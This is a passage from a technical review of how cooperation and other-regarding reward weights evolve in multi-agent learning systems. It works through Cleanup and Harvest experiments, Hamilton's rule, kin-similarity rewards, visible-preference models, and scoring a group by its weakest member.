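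In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) obtained cooperation from purely selfish learners. Their agents learned to choose their own partners and to retaliate against defectors. Learning to choose partners may explain why the agents needed no reward for helping.

The matching procedure also depends on a reliable measure of cooperation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available in such games. Their measure for Harvest is rather crude, because an agent with few points may have held back for the others' sake, but it may also be bad at picking apples or have been fined often.

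### One network for the whole group

The last arrangement evolves the agents' policies and reward networks in two separate populations. For each episode, the program draws five policies at random and a single reward network, which all five agents share. Each policy's fitness depends on its own agent's points, and the reward network's fitness depends on the five agents' total points.

Although their members were grouped at random, these groups did as well as the matched ones and as agents with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand. Because the agents in a group share a network, no group contains both caring and selfish agents, which removes the comparison that caring weights lose in the first arrangement. In the invented example, a network that sends all five agents to the river adds 100 apples to the group's total, and a selfish network adds none.

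| Reward network | Partners | Points that decide copying of the network | Total in Cleanup | Total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | Near 0 | About 400 |
| None | Matched | – | Same as with random partners | Same as with random partners |
| One per agent | Random | Own | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Matched | Own | Very high | Very high |
| One per group | Random | Group's | As high as matched | As high as matched |

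Policies in the shared arrangement are still under selfish selection. A policy that avoids the river while others clean it earns more apples, so the search copies it. Cooperation survives because learning updates policies far more often than copying does, and keeps moving them back towards the behaviour the shared network rewards.

It is less clear how the search identifies a good reward network. Policies change networks every episode, so a group's behavior in one episode mostly reflects what its members learned under earlier networks. One possible explanation is that each policy receives its latest network-generated reward as an input, which would let it act differently under different networks. Wang and colleagues liken the evolved network to a form of communication. If agents use the network this way, some of the cooperation comes from a shared signal rather than from care for others,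 and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The shared arrangement also changes both who owns the weights and whose points count. To separate these effects, an experiment could give each agent its own network but score that network on the group's total. By the arithmetic above, a caring weight adds 20 apples to any group it joins, so this search should favour it even without matching or sharing. The search would probably be slower, because four other networks also affect each group's total. Until someone runs this version, we won't know whether group scoring is enough by itself or sharing is also necessary.

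The error bands in the published graphs show variation among members of a population, not among independent runs of evolution. Members copy one another, so they are likely to vary less than separate runs would. The gaps between arrangements are large, but the graphs show little about how often a new run would produce the same result.

### Equality, fines and restraint

The backward-looking version of the shared network, which uses running totals, produced very high equality in Harvest. The forward-looking version beat the agents without a reward network, but it was less stable, usually reached lower totals, and tended to divide the harvest less equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that it does worse because the agents must learn good predictions before the reward network is useful.

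Fines account for part of the gap in Harvest, since each one lowers the group's total by 51 points. Agents with forward-looking or individually owned networks fined one another more often than agents with the shared backward-looking network. The groups also differed in sustainability, which is the average time step at which agents collect apples. Agents without a reward network stripped the field very early, while agents with one spread their picking over much more of the episode.

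In Cleanup, fines were rarer, but equality rose and fell during training and was generally lower than in Harvest, even when the group's total was high. A search that scores the total does not penalize this inequality, and a group may harvest more if some agents stay at the river.

The same split appears in Cleanup among very different agents:

- *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. Across all the settings tried, no group with more than 20 points had every member above zero.
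- In a recording that Willis and colleagues describe, three agents cleaned part-time before they shared rewards. After training with sharing, one of them had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples.
- In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven trained language-model agents divided into three that ate 57 to 60 apples each, three that ate none, and one helper that barely moved.
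- In a Cleanup-like world from *OpenSocialJax*, five copies of one language model played together. According to the agents' own notes, one copy ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing.

None of these studies evolved reward weights. Cleanup itself seems to push groups to split into eaters and cleaners, and evolved weights that count everyone's apples do little to prevent that split.

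### The weights that evolved

Wang and colleagues examined the shared backward-looking networks after 150 million training steps. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights had evolved to nearly zero, so only one hidden unit had much effect. They conclude that agents needed only to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, and the constants followed a similar pattern. They suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep agents from taking too much.

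Another invented example shows how two opposed units could do this. Let S be the sum of all five running totals. One unit outputs S and has an output weight of 1. The other outputs the amount by which S exceeds 20 and has an output weight of −2. The added reward rises until S reaches 20, then falls, reaching zero at 40 and turning negative beyond that. If the group eats apples at a steady pace, S settles at 40 times the number eaten per step, so the added reward peaks at 500 apples per episode. This network therefore rewards agents when the group eats at a moderate pace and penalizes them when it eats too fast.

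Opposite signs could also mean that the network subtracts one agent's rewards from another's, as in inequity aversion. Wang and colleagues designed the network with this resemblance in mind. But the first-layer weights, which set how much each player counts, ended up positive and otherwise arbitrary, so the network seems more likely to limit eating in general than to carefully compare self and others.

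The Cleanup network closely resembles a preference set by hand in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). Each of the paper's five agents learned from its own reward plus a weight times the average of the others' running totals. Over eight runs, these agents collected 1,530 apples on average, more than any other type in the comparison. But the richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

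Another type, which combined inequity aversion with an estimate of each agent's future reward, divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally but collected about 12% fewer apples. When Mohamed and colleagues picked the best Cleanup settings by total harvest, they got agents that received the others' true rewards. Picking by Nash welfare, a type of average that falls towards zero if any agent is left with nothing, gave them agents that had to estimate those rewards. They tuned the settings by ordinary search rather than evolution, but the choice of fitness score would matter in the same way to an evolutionary search.

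### Whether this design could produce a hierarchy

When agents share a reward network, its weights cannot lastingly favor one policy over another. All five agents use the same 14 parameters, and in the next episode the same policies will probably have a different network and different partners. Wang and colleagues attribute the arbitrary first-layer weights to this random mixing. A different agent may be third in the list each time, so the weight on that position has no consistent meaning, and there is little selection pressure for it to differ from the weight on the fourth.

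Within a single episode, a shared network can still favour some players. An agent's own number comes first in its list, but the paper does not specify how the other four are ordered. Suppose they keep a fixed order and the network gives weight only to the second position. Agent 1 then cares about agent 2, and the other four all care about agent 1. Care received minus care given is 3 for agent 1, 0 for agent 2, and −1 for each of the rest. If the others follow in rotation instead, each agent cares about the next one and none ranks above another. Since the evolved first-layer weights were arbitrary, some favouritism by position may have existed, but it would have lasted only 1,000 steps and would not have been tied to any particular policy.

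When each agent has its own network, some agents can care more than others. If partners are random, selection removes the more caring agents. Matching protects them by keeping them away from agents that care less. It also prevents one-way service, which requires both givers and takers in the same group. Neither arrangement lets agents direct care at a particular partner they have met before.

Selection on policies also works against permanent cleaners, because a policy that always cleans earns few apples and the search tends to replace it with a copy of one that earns more. Agents may still split into eaters and cleaners during an episode, since learning can recreate the split, but the same line of policies is unlikely to keep cleaning across generations. The equality score for one episode cannot show whether the same policies always clean or take turns. Mohamed and colleagues therefore kept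 each agent's identity fixed and averaged its rewards over many episodes, and their cleaners still earned little.

The lack of a ranked society in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that evolution avoids hierarchy. The group's fitness score doesn't penalise hierarchy. A fairer test would let agents keep their partners and evolve a separate network for each position or job, with the group's total as fitness. The weights could then become hierarchical if one-way service produced more apples, or stay equal if it didn't.

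### Access to other agents' rewards

All the reward networks receive the exact rewards or predictions of every player. Wang and colleagues chose this to separate the effect of evolution from the quality of the information, and proposed noisy signals such as a smile or a frown as a next step. Assuming access to exact information is still common. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also does so, and defends the assumption as reasonable for individuals who know each other well.

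Mohamed and colleagues removed agents' access to each other's rewards. During training, their agents still observe what others see and do. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same model to another agent's situation to estimate that agent's reward. For example, an agent that has learned an apple is worth one point will credit a neighbour with one point for eating an apple.

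In Cleanup, agents with these estimates collected about as many apples as agents with the true rewards. In a version of Harvest, the best agents with estimates doubled the total of selfish learners but fell well short of agents with the true rewards. The method relies on agents valuing the same things. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as highly as the others, the groups still cooperated, but neither agents with the true rewards nor those with estimates gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

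Agents that estimated one another's rewards often shared more equally than agents that knew them exactly. Mohamed and colleagues think true rewards can mislead an agent that dislikes being ahead. Whenever it has just eaten, it appears to be far ahead of a cleaner, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. If its aversion is strong, it stops eating altogether. Their best estimating agents avoid this by also judging the cleaner's future prospects. People tuned the social weights in this study too, so it is unknown whether evolution would find the same weights when agents have to estimate one another's rewards.

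### Later tests of individual and group selection

No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared, but researchers have tested parts of its logic in other settings. For example, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) studies kinship, one of the mechanisms that Wang and colleagues suggested trying next.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similarly selfish results under individual selection with random partners. Three language models wrote game strategies under instructions to be either selfish or collective. A population of 512 simulated users then played in random groups and tended to copy the model and instruction of users who had earned more. In groups of 64, selfish instructions spread to 81–91% of users across three social dilemmas, and welfare fell to 4–23% of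 the possible range.

Groups of four did better. Users with collective instructions made up 40% of the population in a game of contributions to a common fund and 56% in a game about a shared resource, with welfare at 65% and 91% respectively. Willis and colleagues attribute this to group selection, since small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance. Two details weaken that explanation. Copying without selection would leave about half the users with collective instructions, so selection favoured them slightly at most. The outcome also hardly changed with the number of games that counted towards a user's score, although averaging over more games should reduce the effect of lucky groupings. The strategies could react to other players' moves in earlier rounds, which may have protected cooperators in small groups.

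Selection on group success does not guarantee cooperation either. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) considers groups that play a Prisoner's Dilemma against one another, in which the less cooperative group always earns more. If any group can meet any other, this advantage eliminates cooperation even without selection inside the groups. This problem did not arise with the shared reward networks because each group had its own field and was scored on its own harvest minus its fines. If groups had gained points by taking apples from other groups, the same selection rule could have favoured reward weights that made agents generous within the group and aggressive towards outsiders.

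## Relatedness and the evolution of caring about others

Selection on individuals can favour a positive weight on another agent's reward when carriers of that weight meet each other more often than they would by chance, as the matched cooperators did in Cleanup and Harvest, or when partners notice the weight and treat its carrier better. Biologists have mostly studied meetings between relatives, while economists have also studied partners who can observe each other's preferences.

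### Hamilton's rule in the donation game

In the donation game, two agents meet once and each decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b. The payoffs are additive, meaning that b and c stay the same whatever the partner does.

If an agent puts a weight of w on its partner's reward, helping changes its learning signal by wb − c. The agent therefore learns to help when wb is greater than c.

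Whether selection favours helping depends on who meets whom. Suppose each agent meets a copy of its own type with probability r, and otherwise a random member of the population. If a fraction p of the population helps, a helper meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper meets one with probability (1 − r)p. Helpers therefore receive rb more than non-helpers on average, and they pay c. Selection favours helping when

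rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964. Biologists call r relatedness, and it is 0.5 for full siblings. The condition doesn't depend on the fraction p, so it is the same whether helpers are rare or common.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a helper does 0.25 points worse than a non-helper at r = 0.25 (0.75 − 1) and 0.5 points better at r = 0.5 (1.5 − 1). An agent whose weight w equals r makes the right choice in both cases, and in every other donation game, because wb > c and rb > c are then the same condition.

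A single game doesn't determine the weight, however. With b = 3 and c = 1, every weight above one third leads to the same behaviour, so at r = 0.5 a weight of 0.4 does as well as 0.5. The two weights lead to different behaviour only if b or c varies. When b is 2.2 and c is still 1, an agent with a weight of 0.4 refuses to help (0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88, which is less than 1), although selection favours helping (0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, which is more than 1). A search that tests agents in a single game may therefore settle on a weight well away from r.

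Hamilton's rule is also less simple when payoffs are not additive. *Survival cost sharing among altruistic full siblings in Mendelian population* models starving siblings that share food, with the altruists splitting the cost of helping. In that model, satisfying the rule is enough for altruism to exist, but not always enough for a purely altruistic population to resist selfish mutants, and the two types may coexist instead.

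### Robots that evolved to share

Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested Hamilton's rule with simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011). Eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could either keep it and receive c points, or give it away, in which case the other seven split b points equally. Each robot passed on its genes in proportion to the points it received, so selection acted on individuals.

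Waibel and colleagues varied relatedness (r) by changing how many robots in a group were clones. A group of eight clones had r = 1, a group of seven clones and one outsider had r of about 0.75, and a group of randomly chosen robots had r = 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each combination, they ran 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations.

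Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but populations came to differ in how much they shared. The robots did not need to recognise their relatives, because each shared item went to everyone else in the group. They also had no memory of past encounters.

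These robots had no reward weights to evolve and learned nothing during their lives. Their 33 genes directly set the connections of a small neural network, including the output that determined whether they shared. The experiment therefore supports the selection half of the argument, rb > c, but doesn't show whether evolution would produce a weight of r in agents that have to learn.

### Rewards weighted by similarity

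*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) describes how agents learn when relatedness sets their reward weights. Each agent has a genotype, which is a string of bits. The reward weight between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match, so agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a weight of 0.75. Each agent learns from the sum of all agents' raw rewards, each multiplied by that agent's similarity to the learner.

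The table below shows what this weight does to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Agent's choice | Signal if the partner helps | Signal if the partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Help, weight 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Refuse, weight 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Help, weight 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Refuse, weight 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |

With a weight of 0, an agent gets one point more by refusing, whatever its partner does, although both agents would do better if both helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a weight of 0.75, an agent gets 1.25 points more by helping, whatever its partner does. Game theorists call this a harmony game, because each agent's best choice is also best for the pair.

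In their first experiment, Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for every possible six-bit string. At each step, every agent played all the others and a copy of itself. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genotypes, so each had to learn separately how to treat each opponent. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was greater than c/b and to defect against the rest. When the agents learned from raw reward alone, they all defected.

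In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. There were eight communities of eight agents. Each community had its own three-bit genotype, and each agent had nine neighbours on average. Rosseau and colleagues varied the proportion of links that crossed between communities. Agents cooperated more when fewer links crossed, and when b was large compared with c.

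Hamilton's rule explains this pattern if an agent responds to the average similarity of its neighbours. If a link to an outsider is a tenth as likely as a link within the community, an average agent has five neighbours with its own genotype and four with other genotypes. Their mean similarity to the agent is about 0.75, so the rule favours cooperation once b is more than 1.34 times c. If all links are equally likely, mean similarity falls to 0.49 and b must be about twice c. Some agents cooperated even without similarity weights, which the rule does not predict. They may have stopped exploring before learning that defection gave more reward.

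Rosseau and colleagues set these weights by formula rather than finding them through a search, and no agent in either experiment reproduced, mutated or died. An agent that gives its opponent's reward a weight of h should cooperate when hb is greater than c, so the match with Hamilton's rule mainly shows that the agents learned the behavior they were rewarded for.

Similarity also differs from relatedness. As Waibel and colleagues explain, Hamilton's original measure of relatedness compares two individuals with the population average. In the 64-agent population, two agents drawn at random match at half their positions, but their relatedness in Hamilton's sense is zero. Rescaling similarity so that its average is zero turns a similarity of h into a relatedness of 2h − 1.

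The correction greatly reduces the number of agents that an agent should help. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that uses raw similarity should help anyone who matches it at three or more of six positions, which is 42 of the 64 agents, counting itself. With the rescaled measure, it should help only those who match at five or six positions, which is seven agents, again counting itself. Agents evolved with raw similarity would therefore be far more generous than Hamilton's rule recommends.

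Rosseau and colleagues expect competition to make agents care mainly about closer relatives in the open-ended version they propose. In that version, agents would live in Neural MMO, a game world where they gather food and water and fight. A parent would give a quarter of its health and resources to each offspring, and genes would sometimes mutate. When food became scarce, helping a distant relative would use up resources that a close relative needed.

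*Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula* had already outlined a plan for this version in 2022, but it was still future work in 2025. Even in that version, evolution would change only the genotypes, and the formula that turns similarity into a reward weight would stay fixed. The experiment therefore could not show whether selection favors that formula over another.

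### Why relatives can have unequal roles

Similarity cannot create rank in a weight matrix, because it is the same in both directions. If agent 1 matches agent 2 at three positions out of four, agent 2 matches agent 1 at the same three, so w_12 equals w_21. Every agent therefore receives as much care as it gives.

This remains true when some agents have more relatives than others. Rosseau and colleagues imagine an agent A that shares 60% of its genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. A receives a total weight of 2.2 (its column sum), compared with 1.8 each for B and C, but A also gives 2.2. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that A might mediate between B and C or join one against the other. Its position could give it influence, but B and C would care about A no more than it cares about them.

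Even when two agents care equally about each other, only one may help if their circumstances differ. Suppose r is 0.5 and either agent's help gives the other 3 points, but agent 1 loses one point by helping and agent 2 loses two. Half the benefit is 1.5, so agent 1 helps and agent 2 does not. The same happens if both lose one point by helping but agent 2's help gives agent 1 only 1.5, since half of that is 0.75. Power can have a similar effect. If agent 2 can seize whatever agent 1 would gain by refusing to help, agent 1 loses little by helping.

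Animals provide extreme cases. Among social insects, sterile workers help their mother, the queen, without giving up any offspring of their own. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) shows that helping to raise others' chicks lowers a bird's survival. The helper and the chick are equally related to each other, but only the helper is in a position to help.

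When costs are unequal, one agent may help the other without being helped in return, even if both give the same weight to the other's reward. In the donation game, a weight of r is right for both roles because each agent already takes its own costs and benefits into account. But a search that used only one game could still produce weights that look hierarchical. With costs of 1 and 2 and a benefit of 3, agent 1 helps if its weight is above one third, and agent 2 helps only if its weight is above two thirds. Agent 1 therefore helps and agent 2 doesn't, whether their weights are 0.9 and 0 or both 0.5, so the search could end with either pair. To interpret the final weights, researchers would have to test them at other costs and benefits.

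Such a search would also need separate weights for each role. However, according to *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), almost all stability concepts in research on evolving preferences assume a symmetric game within one population, where players have no distinct roles.

### When partners can see what an agent cares about

Unrelated agents may also evolve to care about each other if caring changes how a partner behaves. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this in 1992, called the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals inherit preferences and act on them. Their actions determine their material payoffs, and individuals with higher payoffs leave more copies of their preferences. The preferences correspond to evolved reward weights, and the material payoffs correspond to fitness. But these models usually leave out learning and assume that the players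 play a Nash equilibrium from the start, where neither can get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own action.

In an early use of the approach, *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) showed that individuals who want to return harm for harm can be more successful, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage. A partner who knows about this desire has a reason not to cause harm. Other researchers have applied the approach to people who refuse unfair offers in bargaining.

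A visible preference can succeed without being kind. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives the example of two individuals who fish in the same lake. If one fishes with effort x and the other with effort y, the first earns (10 − y/2)x − x². Two selfish individuals each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16.

Suppose a mutant puts a weight of −0.5 on its partner's payoff, and the partner can see this. The mutant fishes harder, with an effort of 4.52. Its selfish partner cuts back to 3.87, because extra effort yields less in a crowded lake. The partner earns about 14.98, while the mutant earns about 16.02, slightly more than each member of a selfish pair, so spite spreads while it is rare. Two spiteful individuals paired together earn only 14.81 each, and the stable weight is −0.2.

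The sign changes if one individual's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork. Adding y/2 to 10 instead of subtracting it gives a stable weight of about +0.33. More generally, Alger reports that with visible preferences the stable weight is above r when efforts increase each other's productivity, below r when they reduce each other's productivity, and at r when neither affects the other, as in the donation game.

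Alger places competition for shared resources and free-riding on public goods among the cases where efforts crowd each other out. Harvest and Cleanup look like such cases, so showing agents each other's weights might favour spite there. This is a guess, because the theory covers pairs in which each agent makes one choice, not larger groups that interact over many steps.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) shows how caring about others can spread through a selfish population when that care is visible. In the main simulations, 10,000 individuals meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each has an inherited trait, δ, between 0 and 1, and values an outcome at (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's. This is equivalent to a reward weight of δ/(1 − δ) on the partner's payoff. Only material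 payoffs affect reproduction.

Defecting against a cooperator yields 5, mutual defection yields 1, and cooperating with a defector yields 0. Salahshour and Couzin vary R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. When R is 4.5, cooperating with a cooperator means giving up half a point, which an individual will do if its δ is above 0.1. Cooperating with a defector means giving up a whole point, which requires a δ above 0.2. Individuals with a δ between these thresholds cooperate with partners who care enough and defect against selfish ones. Caring can therefore raise an individual's own payoff by earning cooperation from these conditional cooperators.

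The population never settled. Conditional cooperators sometimes failed to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators earned more and replaced them. Defectors then exploited the unconditional cooperators and became common, after which conditional cooperators did better again.

Cooperation evolved only when R was above 4. Below that, an agent gives up more payoff by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, and no value of δ produces a conditional cooperator. The donation game is exactly at this boundary, because helping lowers an agent's payoff by c whatever the partner does. An agent with a fixed weight then helps everyone or no one, so it cannot reward a partner for caring. Relatedness is therefore decisive in the donation game, but less so in games where mutual cooperation brings an extra gain.

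Salahshour and Couzin evolved the reward weights but included no ranks. Unequal roles still appeared in one variant of the Snowdrift game, in which each player wants the other to do a job but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. When pairs had to settle on definite actions, one evolved individual in each pair cooperated and the other defected. Because partners were randomly reassigned each time, no individual kept either role permanently.

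### Hidden preferences and the return of selfishness

The usual objection to this approach is that preferences are hard to see. If a partner cannot detect an agent's care, it cannot respond to it, and generosity only lowers the agent's own payoff. Alger reports that when preferences are hidden and meetings are random, selfishness resists every rival except preferences that lead to the same choices. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, credit Güth and Kliemt with a related result from 1998, that conditional cooperators cannot survive when nobody can recognise them.

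Visible signs of care do not fully answer the objection, since selfish individuals may learn to fake them. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, consider a sign that they cannot fake. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can let an AI system act for them, including one that can only cooperate, and the other player sees which one they choose. A selfish player who chooses the cooperative system has to cooperate too.

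Without the AI, when conditional cooperators are rare, they expect others to defect, so they defect too and earn the same as selfish players. Because earnings are equal, selection doesn't act on their preferences, which survive without affecting behaviour. The restricted AI helps them at first by letting them cooperate with each other, but selfish players can see the restriction and exploit it. Selfish players then earn more and become more common, until nobody chooses the restricted AI. If players can refuse to play after seeing the other's choice, one possible outcome is that both types adopt the restricted AI and earn the same.

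Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that designers can decide how much artificial agents see of their partners, and simulates AI farmers that can read each other's written principles before trading. This visibility helped only when other farmers acted on what they read. Principles that only required farmers to share their output with humans soon disappeared. Principles that also required them to refuse trade with selfish farmers lasted longer, because selfish farmers could then lose business.

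### Assortment, partner choice and repeated play

Caring about others can survive even when partners can't see it, if those who care meet each other often enough. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that when preferences are hidden and relatedness is r, evolution favours a preference called *Homo moralis*. An individual with this preference puts a weight of 1 − r on its actual payoff and r on the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. In the donation game, helping changes this weighted sum by −c(1 − r) + (b − c)r = rb − c. *Homo moralis* therefore helps under the same conditions as an agent that puts a weight of r on its partner's reward.

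The two preferences can lead to different choices in other games. In a Stag Hunt, hunting hare always gives a reward of 1, while hunting stag gives 3 if both agents hunt stag and 0 otherwise. Suppose r is 0.5 and everyone hunts hare. An agent with a weight of 0.5 on its partner's reward values hare at 1.5 and stag at 0.5, so it stays with hare. *Homo moralis* values hare at 1 and stag at 1.5, because it puts half the weight on the reward it would get if its partner made the same choice. Alger concludes that a weight of r on the partner's reward is not always stable in such games, while *Homo moralis* is. A weight matrix cannot express the *Homo moralis* preference, because that preference depends on a reward that nobody has received.

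Alger and Weibull take assortment as given, but agents can also create it by choosing their partners. In Wang and Wu's model, individuals can leave a partner whenever they and someone else would both do better together. Even when preferences are hidden, the ones that prevail are what Wang and Wu call parochial efficient. Individuals with these preferences value only interactions with their own type, and want the highest total payoff from them. They therefore weight their own and their partner's payoffs equally within their type, and don't care about anyone outside it. The model assumes that finding a new partner is easy, which would favour this sorting.

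Agents that play together for long enough may not need to see each other's preferences, because behaviour can reveal them. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compared selfish learners with learners that had a more egalitarian aim. The egalitarian learners tried to raise the pair's total payoff when both earned about the same, and to narrow the gap when one was ahead. Pairs played a repeated donation game, in which a player could give up c = 1 to give its partner b = 2, and each learner gradually adjusted its strategy to its partner's.

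About 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, but most pairs did when one of the two learners had the egalitarian aim. The egalitarian learner began to cooperate depending on its partner's moves, until cooperating became the selfish partner's best choice too. Both parts of the aim were necessary. Selfish partners exploited learners that cared only about the total reward, and learners that cared only about equality ended up with equal but low rewards.

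McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful of the two learning rules spread through a randomly paired population. When payoffs were counted after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning took over. After about 60 steps, the egalitarian rule took over even when it started out very rare. Selection depended only on each learner's own payoff, and partners never saw each other's aims. The evidence is limited to two rules written by hand, but it suggests that individual selection can favour an egalitarian aim when partners stay together long enough to adapt to each other. Wang and colleagues' agents in Cleanup and Harvest changed partners after every episode, so a selfish partner had little chance to learn that a particular agent would reward its cooperation.

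## Rewarding a group by its worst-off member

A search that scores reward weights by a group's total harvest gives equal and unequal harvests of the same size the same score. Suppose four agents collect 9, 1, 1 and 1 apples in one group and 3 apples each in another. Both groups total 12, so the search is equally likely to copy either set of weights. If the score is instead the smallest individual harvest, the first group gets 1 and the second gets 3, so the search favours the second group's weights.

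The minimum can also serve as the reward that agents learn from during their lives. Each agent then puts all its weight on whichever agent is currently poorest. At any moment, W looks like the collapsed authoritarian matrix, in which only one agent's reward counts. But the weight moves to another agent as soon as the poorest one catches up, so it stays on the same agent permanently only if that agent is always the poorest.

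### What the minimum measures

The minimum is not a measure of equality, as four possible harvests show.

| Harvest | Total | Minimum | Maximum | Equality score | Slope by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | 12 | 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (12, 3, 3, 3) | 21 | 3 | 12 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third groups have the same minimum, although one agent in the third group has four times as much as the others. A minimum score doesn't penalise that lead, and it gives agents no reason to destroy the leader's apples, whereas inequity aversion sometimes does. It also ranks (2, 2, 2, 2) above (9, 1, 1, 1), because the lowest share is one apple larger, even though the total harvest is a third smaller.

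Rewarding a group by its worst-off member favours equality mainly when food can move from rich agents to poor ones, or when agents compete for the same food. An apple can then raise the group's score only if it goes to the poorest agent.

### Foraging under three group scores

Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2022), in *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, compared scoring a group of four foragers by the mean, minimum or maximum amount of food its members collected. In 2025 they published a longer version in Frontiers in Robotics and AI, *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*. It reports the same foraging experiment with the same main results, so it is not an independent replication. It adds a second task, a definition of the despotic index, and a discussion of other ways to score a group.

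The despotic index measures how steeply food falls from the richest agent to the poorest. It is the slope of the amounts collected when agents are ranked by those amounts. Schossau and colleagues define the slope only in words, so the last column of the table above uses the slope of a fitted straight line. Unlike the Gini coefficient, this slope depends on the total amount of food. If every agent in the (9, 1, 1, 1) group collected twice as much, the slope would double to 4.8, but the equality score would stay at 0.5.

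In the genetic algorithm version, the agents start in the corners of a 16-by-16-tile room filled with food and have 100 time steps to collect it. They can also beep to one another and hand over food. Each agent's genes specify its controller, a small network of logic gates. Over 50,000 generations, the algorithm copies agents in proportion to their scores.

Schossau and colleagues formed the groups in two ways. For a clonal group, they made three copies of an agent, ran all four together, and used the result to score the original. For a mixed group, they drew four agents at random from the population. In both cases an agent's score came from the whole group's result, so neither method is individual selection in the sense used in the Cleanup and Harvest experiment.

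Across 40 runs of each combination, clonal groups scored by the mean or the minimum collected the most food, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Clonal groups scored by the minimum shared the food almost equally, while those scored by the mean shared it less equally. Mixed groups scored by the minimum were less equal than clonal ones, but more equal than groups scored by the mean or maximum.

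Scoring by the maximum concentrated the food in one agent, even in groups of clones. The other three may have kept out of its way or handed it their food. Four agents with identical genes and scores can still end up with very unequal amounts.

Schossau and colleagues then used the three scores as rewards in Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation. The room was only 8 by 8 tiles, and agents could see all of it. Either each agent had its own table, or a central controller used a single table to choose all four agents' moves together from 256 combinations. Agents collected more food under central control with all three scores. The minimum again gave the flattest distribution and the maximum the steepest. Both papers attribute more equal results to "decentralized (group-level)" control, but they use "group-level" elsewhere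 for central control, so the phrase probably refers to central control here too.

In the second task, agents had to cross an intersection, and their reward depended on how quickly they reached a goal. Rewarding the group by its worst-off member again produced more equal results, and this time also better group performance, especially under group-level selection.

These experiments show that the choice of group score can affect equality without reducing the harvest, but they did not test purely selfish agents or evolved reward weights. The 2025 abstract states that the agents did better than purely selfish ones, yet every agent in all three schemes received a group score. In the genetic algorithm the genes determined behaviour directly, and in Q-learning the researchers fixed the reward.

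Agents can also easily get equal rewards when foraging in a room full of food, because none of them has to do an unrewarded job. Cleanup has such a job, so raising the lowest reward there would require agents to take turns doing it or to share apples.

Some tasks need only one member of a group to succeed. *s³* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents to solve problems together and rewards the whole team if at least one member reaches the correct answer, minus a small penalty for the text they generate. According to the paper, rewarding the average would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. Rewarding the minimum would give the team nothing unless every agent was right. Rewarding the best member makes sense for such a team because a correct answer is useful to everyone, whereas one forager's food doesn't feed the others unless the forager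 shares it.

### Unequal captures under a shared reward

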